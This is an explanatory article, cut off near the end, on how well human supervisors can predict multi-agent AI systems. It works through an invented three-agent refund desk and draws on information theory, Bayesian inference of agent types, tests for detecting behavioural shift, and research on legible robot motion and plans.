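# Predictability of multi-agent systems to human collaborators and the role of transparency

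## What it means for a group of agents to be predictable to people

A multi-agent system is a set of software systems or robots that act in the same task or environment and affect one another. Each member, called an agent, takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions towards a goal. Engineers have long built such systems from robots and automated controls, and companies now also build them from large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. People who use, work with or supervise these agents often have to decide what to do before the agents have acted. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what an agent, or the whole group, will do in a given situation. It depends as much on what the person knows about the agents as on the agents themselves.

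### A refund desk with three agents

Suppose an online shop runs its customer-service desk with three language-model agents and one human supervisor. The cost agent is instructed to keep refunds low, and the retention agent to keep customers. The fraud agent works from a memory of earlier cases in which customers cheated the shop. An orchestrator, a program that divides up work and assigns the parts to other agents, reads each incoming request and passes it to whichever agent is free.

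A customer writes to a shop on day 32 to say that a pair of headphones broke on day 29. The shop accepts returns for thirty days, but the policy doesn't specify which date counts. The cost agent would use the date of the message and refuse. The retention agent would use the date of the fault and refund in full. The fraud agent would find a similar claim in its memory, in which the headphones turned out to work, and ask for the item back before deciding. When the customer phones to ask whether the money is coming, the supervisor knows the policy and has read hundreds of past decisions but still can't say, because the answer depends on which agent happened to be free.

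Each agent is working as instructed, and all three would probably give the same answer to an easy request, such as one about a parcel that never arrived.

The desk is invented but realistic. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents because it requires judgement. Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen, a toolkit for building teams of agents, includes a refund chatbot made of three AI agents and one human, in which a triage agent works out what the customer wants and decides who handles it.

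### Predictable, consistent, reliable

People use "consistency", "perceived consistency" and "reliability" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Consistency is how similarly agents behave in the same situation, across repeated runs of one agent or across several agents. Perceived consistency is how consistent the behaviour looks to the person watching. Reliability is how often the behaviour is right, by whatever standard the organization sets.

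An agent can be predictable but unreliable. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of what goes wrong when agents' memories drift, includes a customer-service agent that has stored in memory that cheap gifts carry no warranty. It rejects every repair request for a gift, although the regulations give gifts the same warranty as anything else. A supervisor who has seen two of these refusals can predict the next one and overrule it.

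Experimental evidence suggests that people cope better with errors of this kind. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost sixteen for accepting wrong advice, so they had a financial reason to learn when Marvin erred. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers learned the pattern better when a simple rule without exceptions separated Marvin's errors from its successes. However, Marvin was a single simulated classifier, and the workers got feedback after every decision. A supervisor of three language-model agents may wait weeks to learn that a refund was a mistake,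 and may never learn that one was wrongly refused.

An agent can be reliable and consistent but still unpredictable. Suppose the fraud agent weighs a customer's entire purchase history, always makes the same decision for the same history, and every decision survives an audit. The supervisor sees only the customer's message, so the agent's perceived consistency is poor when two people with the same headphone story get opposite answers. Bansal and colleagues describe this mechanism as a representation mismatch, in which cases that differ for the model look identical to the person, who then cannot understand why the model succeeds on one and fails on the other.

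People can also mistake an unpredictable agent for a predictable one. If the retention agent approves half of all borderline requests more or less at random, but writes every reply in the same warm tone, a supervisor who skims a few replies a week may think it has a settled policy.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are. They run the agent on the same task several times, take the share of successes $p$, compute $(2p-1)^2$, and average the result over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This is appropriate for a measure of consistency, but it means that a high score alone should not reassure anyone. The researchers also point out that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from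 one that fails at random at the same rate.

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency and predictability as parts of reliability, and call an agent predictable when its stated confidence matches its actual success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, uses the word the same way. Predictability in this sense is about how well an agent forecasts its own performance. The supervisor with a customer on the line needs to forecast the agent's action, and may be unable to even when the agent's confidence is perfectly accurate. For example, an agent can report that it is 90 per cent sure its decision is correct without revealing whether the decision is a refund.

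### Where the differences come from

What makes two AI agents different from each other in the first place? Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, collect answers from game theory, economics, psychology and biology. Agents can attach different values to the same outcome. They can follow different decision strategies. They can differ in capacity and perception, which leaves each with incomplete knowledge, and they can adapt to different individual experiences. This is a position paper, and its list is a synthesis of theories, many of them about people or animals, with no measurement of how much each factor matters in software. It still covers most of what goes on at the desk:

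- Objectives: the cost agent and the retention agent read the same message and work towards opposite endings.
- Memory and experience: the fraud agent asks for the headphones back because of a case that the other two never handled.
- Training or underlying model: two retention agents with identical instructions, built on models from different companies, may settle on a full refund and a partial one.
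- Information held: an agent that can open the purchase history sees a loyal customer where an agent without access sees a stranger.
- Randomness: language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the retention agent may refund on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday.

Carichon and colleagues' list leaves out randomness, which is reasonable because chance does not make one agent a different entity from another. When agents differ in objectives, memory, model or information, behavior varies depending on which agent is acting. A screen that shows which agent has the request can remove much of that uncertainty if the supervisor knows something about the agent. The screen does not help with random variation within a single agent, where the supervisor can at best learn how likely each outcome is.

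Several of these sources affected refund decisions in recent tests. *DRIP-R* (2026) gave language-model agents retail cases that the written policy leaves ambiguous, and varied the persona in their instructions. In all four models, agents with a "direct" persona denied the most requests and agents with a "very helpful" persona the fewest. The association was statistically clear but modest (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.19). The models differed in whether they replaced denials with full refunds, partial refunds or escalations. "Be very helpful" is close to the retention agent's instructions, although a persona is not quite an objective.

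Memory can have a much larger effect, at least on a single borderline decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a borderline request in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. When it saw three near-copies of the request labeled "deny", it approved in none of six. It approved in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve", and again in all six when they had no labels. A supervisor who knew which past cases the agent saw, but not what outcome the record gave them, could not have predicted the decision. Six attempts at one request can illustrate this effect but not show how common it is.

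An agent may also fail to get the information it is missing. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated complaints in which the agents had to find out facts they did not start with. They did fairly well when the problem was clear and an appropriate remedy was easy to identify, but struggled when they had to keep asking questions over several turns. If the agents at the desk have the same weakness, each will often decide without the information it lacked at the start.

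None of this requires the agents to be opponents. Carichon and colleagues distinguish collaborative settings, where all agents share one objective, from competitive ones, where one agent's success is another's failure, and from mixed-motive settings in between. In their mixed-motive example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company respond to an earthquake. All aim to deliver aid, but profit, publicity and political leverage lead them to disagree on the details. The refund desk is also mixed-motive. Its three agents all aim to resolve the request, so they appear to act as one until a borderline case arises.

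### Why joint work needs predictability

Disagreement between the agents becomes a problem when one party's next step depends on another's, though it might be tolerable if the supervisor only read monthly totals. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues listed mutual predictability among ten challenges for making automation a "team player", because people can plan their own actions, including the work of coordinating, only if they can tell roughly what the others will do. Human teams become predictable through long experience together or, where staff turnover is high, through fixed procedures. Both are harder with an agent that keeps adapting, since each adjustment may make the agent more useful while making the supervisor's experience of it out of date.

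*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for building robots that work as teammates, reduces much of that list to three requirements. Observability means each party lets the others see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team and the task. At the desk, a screen showing that the cost agent has the headphone request would provide this. Predictability means others can foresee a party's actions well enough to rely on them when planning. The cost agent would be more predictable, for example, if the supervisor knew that it counts days from the message. Directability means the parties can influence one another's behaviour, by command or by something as light as a warning. A button that holds the refusal or moves the request elsewhere would provide this.

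The three support one another, but none can replace the others. A supervisor who can stop any decision but cannot predict what the agents will decide has to review every decision. Prediction alone is not enough either, because a supervisor who foresees a wrongful refusal still needs the power to stop it.

Johnson and colleagues treat legibility as part of predictability for simplicity, but the two are worth separating. Legibility is how quickly an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions. If an agent starts by asking about earlier returns, the supervisor knows at once that it is checking for fraud, but may not be able to predict the result. They also warn designers against maximising any of the three requirements, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. The aim is to provide enough information to support the work that the parties share. Their examples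 are mostly robots, but the argument applies fairly directly to language-model agents because it depends on how people plan, not on what the machine is made of.

### Opacity, transparency and trust

Opacity means that a person cannot see an agent's goals, knowledge, plans or messages, or cannot tell which agent acted. If the shop signs all replies "Customer Care", even a supervisor who knows every agent's instructions cannot tell which agent wrote a given reply. Any partner is somewhat opaque. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that others' beliefs, goals and capabilities are only partly observable, and adds that fluent conversation does not by itself establish shared understanding. Mistaking fluency for understanding is a particular risk with language-model agents, which can explain a decision smoothly without identifying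 what drove it.

Transparency is any measure that gives people the missing information in a form they can use. A trace, which is a time-ordered record of the agents' messages, tool uses and decisions, might contain everything about the headphone request but still be useless to someone who has thirty seconds before the customer hangs up.

The person uses the information to build a mental model, a working idea of what an agent can do and how it will behave. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee with military uses in mind, describes such models as the way team members anticipate one another. The committee judged that a team of people and AI will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. With several agents, the supervisor needs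 a model of each one and some idea of how the orchestrator chooses between them.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. The review gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. More trust is therefore not always better, and Mirsky and colleagues likewise set appropriate reliance as the goal of design, rather than maximum acceptance.

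A person working with a group of agents may trust each agent separately or the group as a whole. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which a person ties trust to a particular component. A supervisor who judges the cost agent and the fraud agent each on its own record has component-specific trust. If the supervisor instead trusts all three agents less after one makes a mistake, that trust is system-wide, and the supervisor will then predict the other two badly even if they have not changed.

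### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much uncertainty a mix of objectives adds, but not whether real agents or people fit those assumptions. Tests of agents alone can measure how much the agents differ, but not whether people working with them would notice or mind. Establishing cause and effect on people requires experiments, which can show that a difference or a display changed someone's trust or performance. Many of these experiments used automated aids or robots with scripted errors, so their results should be applied with caution to language-model agents, which also talk, explain and persuade. Field studies and interviews include people whose jobs depend on the agents, but they can rarely isolate a cause. A design proposal describes a possible remedy, which may not have been built, and only a test with users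 can establish whether it helps supervisors.

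## Why differences between agents make a group harder to predict, in theory

The supervisor of the refund desk can't be sure of the next decision, partly because each agent's decisions vary by chance and partly because the supervisor often doesn't know which agent has the request. With information theory, we can measure these two sources of uncertainty separately and calculate how much uncertainty showing the agent's name on the screen could remove.

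### Chance and identity

A simpler desk has two agents and receives only borderline refund requests. Agent A refunds 90 per cent of them, agent B refunds 10 per cent, and each handles half. The supervisor knows all this but can't see which agent has which request. Half of all requests end in a refund, so the supervisor's best guess about any one request is right 50 per cent of the time.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome before seeing it. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, the formula is

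$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Mutual information measures how far the uncertainty about one thing falls, on average, when someone learns another. Applied to an agent's action and its name, the two quantities fit together:

$$H(\text{action}) = H(\text{action} \mid \text{agent}) + I(\text{action}; \text{agent})$$

$H(\text{action})$ is the supervisor's uncertainty about an action when the supervisor doesn't know which agent is acting. $H(\text{action} \mid \text{agent})$ is the average uncertainty that remains when the supervisor does know, and $I(\text{action}; \text{agent})$ is how much knowing the agent reduces the uncertainty on average.

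At the two-agent desk, the supervisor's uncertainty without names is 1 bit. A and B each do one thing 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, which gives each an entropy of 0.47 bits. Knowing the agent's name therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits. The supervisor can guess "refund" for A and "refusal" for B, and will be right 90 per cent of the time.

If both agents are instead copies of one agent that refunds at random half the time, an observer who doesn't know which agent is acting still faces 1 bit of uncertainty, and their best guess is still right 50 per cent of the time. Knowing the agent's name no longer helps, so making agents the same does not necessarily make them predictable.

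| Desk | Bits without names | Bits with names | Best guess right without names | Best guess right with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refunds 90%, B refunds 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 50% | 90% |
| Both refund 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Both refund 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 90% | 90% |
| A refunds 90%, B refunds 60% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 75% | 75% |
| A refunds 90%, B refunds 10%, A handles nine in ten requests | 0.68 | 0.47 | 82% | 90% |

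If B refunds 60 per cent of requests, knowing which agent has a request reduces the supervisor's uncertainty a little but never changes the best guess, which is "refund" for both agents. It does let the supervisor tell a customer "almost certainly" when A has the request and "probably" when B does. If A handles nine requests in ten, the agents differ as much as before, but the supervisor can predict most decisions without knowing which agent has the request. An orchestrator that assigns requests in a regular pattern can therefore offset some of the unpredictability caused by differences between agents.

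The formula treats everything the supervisor can't see as chance, including the purchase histories behind the fraud agent's decisions. Showing those histories would help the supervisor predict decisions that the agent's name doesn't help predict. An agent's name can contribute at most $I(\text{action}; \text{agent})$, and it contributes that much only if the supervisor already knows each agent's refund rate, so it doesn't help a supervisor on their first day.

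Some engineers raise this mutual information on purpose. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same equation to an agent's whole trajectory, the record of what it observes and does. The game-playing agents in the study shared one neural network and tended to behave alike. In simulated football, for example, they all chased the ball. The researchers rewarded agents for trajectories that revealed which agent had produced them. In a small maze game, four agents trained this way collected dots in different rooms, when they might otherwise have competed in one. More recent work continues in this direction. *R3DM* (2025) rewards a close link between an agent's role and its future behaviour, and *AIR* (2024) relies on being able to infer an agent's identity from its trajectory and chosen action.

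Specialised agents may well do better work, but these methods can unintentionally make the group harder to predict. The equation implies that, if the randomness within each agent stays the same, every added bit of difference between agents adds one bit of uncertainty for anyone who can't see the agents' names.

### Working out which agent is acting

A supervisor without names can still learn by watching, provided the same agent keeps acting. Suppose one agent handles all of an afternoon's requests, and the supervisor starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is A after one refund:

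$$P(A \mid \text{refund}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

After a second refund, the probability that the agent is A is $0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)$, or 98.8 per cent. Each refund multiplies the odds on A by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. After two refunds, the supervisor should put the probability of a third at 89 per cent, which is almost as good a forecast as knowing the agent's name would allow.

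An observer can identify the agent this quickly because A and B behave so differently. If B refunded 60 per cent of requests, the probability that the agent is A would be only 69 per cent after two refunds. Differences between agents make an unnamed agent's first action harder to predict, but they also make the agent easier to identify from its actions. Legibility depends on the same kind of difference.

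In game theory, a type is a complete pattern of behaviour that a player might follow. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied how well a software agent can predict an unfamiliar partner by starting with a list of possible types and updating their probabilities. They proved that the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as the partner's own randomness allows if the partner keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and the agent gave every type on the list some initial probability. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and it describes an ideal learner rather than a busy supervisor.

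The learner doesn't always need to identify the partner's type to predict its actions. In one of their examples, two types of partner behave identically until the learner makes a certain move. Each time the learner makes that move, the partner may switch permanently to another action, with a probability of 10 per cent for one type and 50 per cent for the other. Once the partner has switched, the learner can predict everything it does without ever being certain of its type. A supervisor, too, needs to know an agent's type only insofar as it helps predict what the agent will do.

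The refund desk doesn't meet the condition that the partner keeps one type, because requests go to whichever agent is free, so the type may change with every request. Albrecht and colleagues show what can go wrong when a partner is randomly assigned one of two types at each step. One type always takes one action and the other always takes a different one. Once the learner has seen both actions, neither type alone can explain them, so the probabilities of both types fall to zero and the learner can't predict anything.

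With A and B, the calculation gives a badly overconfident answer because it assumes that one agent handled every request. After a hundred requests from a mixed queue, the numbers of refunds and refusals will typically differ by about eight by chance. If there are eight more refunds than refusals, the calculation puts the odds that A handled every request at 43 million to one. The supervisor would then expect refunds 90 per cent of the time but get them 50 per cent.

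Albrecht and colleagues also analyse a rule that adds up the evidence from each step instead of multiplying it, which lets the learner recognise changing types. At the mixed desk, a learner using this rule would correctly settle on even odds. But if A handled every request, the learner's confidence in A would level off at 82 per cent. The researchers could guarantee correct results only when the types never choose the same action and never choose at random, and A and B meet neither condition.

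It can also be hard to list the possible types. Much of the research on this problem concerns ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it hasn't met before. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Bayesian updating is the main way to infer a teammate's type, and researchers often start by treating all types as equally likely. But *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) notes that designers may not know the true types or their full range, particularly when the teammates are people. Its method instead groups teammates by similar behaviour, and adds and drops estimates for teammates as they come and go.

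Even a correct list of agent types can be too coarse. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) warns that individuals of one type can differ, and that an agent whose training ignores those differences may learn a fragile strategy. At the desk, the label "retention agent" might cover two agents built on different models. More specific names could remove some of a supervisor's uncertainty.

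### When a familiar agent changes

Suppose the supervisor has learned A's habits, and A then saves to memory several cases in which headphones reported as broken turned out to work. A's refund rate on borderline requests falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The supervisor still expects A to refund nine in ten of these requests, but A now refuses them four times as often as before.

An outdated expectation can be worse than none. Information theorists measure how surprising an outcome is by $-\log_2$ of the probability that a person gave it beforehand. Someone who knows nothing about A and expects a refund half the time is surprised by 1 bit per decision. The supervisor who still expects a refund 90 per cent of the time is surprised by 1.42 bits on average, because they gave each refusal only a 10 per cent chance. If the supervisor used the correct rate of 60 per cent, the average would be 0.97 bits.

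If the supervisor learns the new rate, the best guess across the whole desk is right 75 per cent of the time with names, down from 90. Without names, it is right 65 per cent of the time, up from 50, because refusals are now the majority and the supervisor can always guess "refusal".

Bayes' rule won't reveal the change if the supervisor's list contains only the old A and the old B. Suppose A handles 20 requests and refunds 12. The surplus of four refunds over refusals puts the odds at 6,561 to one that the agent is A, because eight refusals are unlikely from the old A but 12 refunds are even less likely from the old B. The agent is A, but the forecast of a 90 per cent chance of a refund is still wrong. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) identifies the general problem that such probabilities rank the types on the list against one another but can't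 show that any of them is correct.

Testing the old picture of A by itself is more useful. If A still refused only 10 per cent of requests, the chance of eight or more refusals in 20 requests would be about 0.04 per cent. A supervisor who calculated this would conclude that A had changed, without needing to know how.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy developed a test of this kind for agents whose expected behaviour varies from moment to moment. It simulates what an agent might have done if the hypothesis about it were true, then checks whether the agent's real actions fit the hypothesis much worse than the simulated ones. In 1,000 simulated interactions between agents that acted at random, the test was correct close to 100 per cent of the time when the fit was scored in suitable ways. Comparing only the overall frequency of each action worked very poorly, because agents with different moment-to-moment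 behaviour had the same totals. Each interaction lasted 10,000 steps, and a supervisor is likely to see far fewer borderline refunds than that.

When the agents adapted to each other, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. An agent may never meet the situations in which its behaviour would depart from the hypothesis, and a passive test cannot then detect the difference. Accuracy improved when the other agent acted at random, which produced a wider range of situations. The same limitation applies at the refund desk. The supervisor cannot learn what A would do with the headphones from months of refund requests for parcels that never arrived, but might learn it from a few invented borderline requests.

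*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model with its own earlier version. The test gives both versions the same prompts and scores the answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. An imaginary gambler then starts with one unit of money and bets on telling the two sets of scores apart. The test reports a change if the gambler reaches 20 units. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. Users can set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger the test.

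The researchers removed the safety training from three small open models and produced ten altered versions of each. For one of them, Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 per cent of the time. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent. Detection took hundreds of prompts or more, which a company could easily run but would be impractical for a supervisor. The shop would also have to keep a copy of A from before the change, including its memory, and choose in advance which behaviour to score.

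Noticing a change quickly can matter as much as noticing it at all. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms at one workbench. Partway through the task, one arm switched type, for example from helping to blocking. After the switch, the two came dangerously close 2.34 times per episode when the other arm carried on as before, and 1.11 times when it had a method of detecting the switch. The methods caught between 30 and 86 per cent of switches within three time steps, or 150 milliseconds. The switch from helper to competitor was the hardest to catch, because both approach the object in similar ways. No people took part, and a refund desk leaves more time to react, but outdated expectations cause trouble there for the same reason.

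*Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lybäck, 1999) defines an agent's trait as the probability of a behaviour in certain situations, together with the rate at which that probability is changing. By this definition, a supervisor who knows that A refunds 90 per cent also needs to know how fast that figure is changing.

### Measuring how different the agents are

Several researchers have proposed measuring the differences within a group with a single number. Experiments are needed to find out how much real agents differ, but the definitions already show the limits of what a supervisor can learn from such a number.

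In *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, Balch (2000) applied Shannon's formula to teams of robots, with $p_i$ as the share of robots in each behavioural class. A team of four identical robots has an entropy of 0 bits, and a team with three of one kind and one of another has 0.81. In simulated football, robots in teams of four all became forwards when they learned from individual rewards. These teams had an entropy of 0 and lost to a standard opponent by four goals to six on average. Teams that learned from a shared reward divided into forwards, goalkeepers and midfielders. They had an entropy of 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2, and won by six goals to four. Variety helped in this game, but Balch notes that uniform teams do better at some other tasks.

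Sorting robots into classes ignores how far apart the classes are. Hierarchic social entropy corrects this by repeating the sorting at every level of tolerance $h$, from very strict to very loose, and adding up the results:

$$S(R) = \int_0^\infty H(R, h)\, dh$$

Here $R$ is the group and $H(R, h)$ is its entropy when robots that differ by no more than $h$ count as the same. For two robots, the result is the distance between them. Balch measures that distance by counting the situations in which they choose differently, giving more weight to common situations. Two robots that differ only in how they react to blue objects would look identical to an observer where there are no blue objects. The method assumes that each robot always does the same thing in the same situation, which rules out most language-model agents.

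Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, allow for randomness by comparing the probabilities with which agents choose their actions. Their measure is the average distance $d$ over all pairs of the $n$ agents:

$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

They designed it for robots with continuous movements. For a yes-or-no decision, a natural equivalent of $d$ is the gap between two agents' refund rates. This gap is 0.8 for A and B, and 0 for the two agents that each refund at random half the time.

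Bettini and colleagues calculate diversity from the agents' behaviour alone, so the score can't reflect what the supervisor knows or sees. The two random agents get the lowest possible score, although nobody can predict what they will do. A and B score 0.8 whether or not the screen shows their names, and whether A handles half the requests or nine in ten.

System Neural Diversity can also change with the number of agents when the supervisor's uncertainty does not. If the shop runs four copies of A and four of B, the supervisor's uncertainty without names is still 1 bit, but System Neural Diversity falls from 0.8 to 0.46 because many pairs are now identical. Balch's measure would in principle stay the same. It also rises as a group gains more agents that all differ from one another. In a simulated navigation task, it rose from 1.5 with two agents to 5.2 with eight, while System Neural Diversity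 stayed at about 1.4 to 1.5. Balch's measure is therefore more informative for someone who has to work out which agent is acting, although it too leaves out what that person can see.

Population entropy, a measure from another line of research, comes closer to the supervisor's problem. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the entropy of the action probabilities averaged over all the agents in a group. If each agent is equally likely to be acting, this is exactly $H(\text{action})$ for a person who sees no names. The researchers rewarded agents in a cooking game for raising population entropy, to create varied practice partners for another agent that would later play with people. They observed that the partners' routines became less predictable, and that one agent threw an onion into a random spot.

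In one kitchen layout, population entropy rose from 0.99 to 1.79. The game has six possible actions, so the maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of six, or about 1.79. At that level, someone who didn't know which agent was acting could predict its next action no better than by guessing at random. Entropy this high could mean either that the agents had become very different from one another or that each had become random, and knowing which agent was acting would help only if they differed.

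## When agents should show their goals and plans, in theory

A person watching an agent may not know its goal, or may know the goal but not how the agent will pursue it. An agent can choose its actions to reduce either kind of uncertainty, but an action that reduces one can increase the other. Roboticists developed most of the theory for robot arms, wheeled robots and cars, whose movements are often the only signal a person gets.

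### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer expects from a robot whose goal they know. It is legible when an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write the two as probabilities, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the robot's path:

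$$\text{predictable: maximise } P(\xi \mid G) \qquad \text{legible: maximise } P(G \mid \xi)$$

The refund desk's supervisor makes both inferences, from agent to action when expecting a refund because agent A has the request, and from action to agent when concluding from two refunds that the agent must be A.

The two properties conflict when a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Anyone who knew the target was the right-hand cup would expect the hand to go straight to it, but for much of that path the hand could be heading for either cup. If the hand swings out to the right, the target becomes clear sooner, but the path is longer and less expected.

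In Dragan and colleagues' model, the observer expects the robot to be efficient, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost $C$ rises. To infer the goal, the observer asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each possible target:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\, \exp\!\big(-[\,C(\xi_{S \to Q}) + C^*(Q \to G) - C^*(S \to G)\,]\big)$$

Here $S$ is the starting point, $Q$ is where the hand is now, and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any path between two points.

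Suppose the cups are 60 cm ahead of the hand and 20 cm apart, both are equally likely targets, and the cost is the length of the path in units of 10 cm. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand cup, the hand is 30.4 cm from that cup and 33.5 cm from the other, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 58 per cent. If the hand has instead swung out to a point 20 cm right of centre, the distances are 31.6 and 42.4 cm, and the probability is 75 per cent. The whole path is 11 per cent longer, and an observer who already knew the target would consider it half as likely as the straight one.

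Predictable and legible motion don't conflict when there is only one cup on the table. Goyal and colleagues point out that predictable motion is also legible when an efficient path to the true goal would make no sense for any other goal.

In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novice users recognised the robot's goal better when it exaggerated its movements within a set limit. Beyond that limit, the movement confused them and they became less confident about what the robot intended. The formula alone does not capture this problem, because it divides all the probability between the listed goals and leaves none for "neither cup". *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) therefore restricts the robot to paths that are not too unexpected.

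### Choosing what to make clear

A robot can also make the wrong thing clear. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a wheeled robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. One moved to make its destination clear, which told people little because it was obviously going to the other end of the corridor. Three signalled which side they would pass on, and two of these adapted their choice to the person's movements. The fifth only avoided collisions.

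People rated the two adaptive robots most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 on a nine-point scale. The robot that signalled its destination scored 4.62 and the one that didn't signal scored 5.05, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also walked more smoothly around all three robots that signalled a side than around the one that signalled its destination. However, their ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly across the five versions. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion helped even distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently improve.

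Telling a supervisor at the refund desk that an agent is trying to resolve the request is as uninformative as showing the robot's destination. It is more useful for the supervisor to know that the agent counts days from the message, because their next step depends on it.

### Legibility in plans and teams

Agents that don't move can still choose actions that reveal their goals. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply this idea to plans made of separate steps. For each possible goal, their simulated observer divides the lowest cost of reaching it by the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the actions seen so far. A ratio of 1 means the actions fit the goal perfectly, and a lower ratio means they would be a detour.

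Suppose an ordinary refund takes an agent three steps, and a fraud check takes four, including a question about earlier returns. If the agent starts with that question, the fraud check still takes four steps, but an ordinary refund would now take four instead of three. The ratio of the usual number of steps to the number now needed is therefore 1 for a fraud check and 0.75 for an ordinary refund. Asking the question first makes the fraud check legible without adding a step.

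In Persiani and Hellström's benchmark problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems left little room for improvement. They also stress that an agent has to judge legibility by the person's picture of the agent, which may be wrong. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that fraud checks start with a question about returns can't tell from that question that a fraud check has begun.

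Teams can benefit even if only one member acts legibly. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, simulated a leader that knew in which order to collect six food items and a follower that had to infer the order from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up an item alone. A legible leader earned a reward for actions that distinguished its target from the other items, so it kept well away from the others. A second kind of leader completed the task as efficiently as it could.

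The researchers ran about 250 simulations of each team on each of seven grids. With a legible leader, followers identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on the smaller grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger ones. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five grids and about equally fast on the other two.

The advantage of a legible leader shrank when the targets could run away. On the smallest of three grids, two hunters caught seven prey in about 90 steps with a legible leader and 113 with an efficient one. On the two larger grids, both kinds of team took equally long. The researchers suggest that efficient leaders gave the prey less chance to cluster, and that this made up for their intentions being less obvious.

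No people took part in these simulations. The follower had a complete list of possible targets and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule, so it probably made better use of the leader's signals than a busy person would.

### Planning to match expectations

Instead of trying to change what others believe about it, as a legible agent does, an agent can try to do what they already expect. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for robots and cars that share a space without communicating. Each agent avoids collisions by using a prediction model to forecast where everyone nearby will go. The model can also forecast the agent's own path, and this forecast approximates what the others expect the agent to do. The method penalizes the agent for departing from it.

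The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If an agent takes action $i$ with probability $q_i$ and the observer predicts that action with probability $p_i$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

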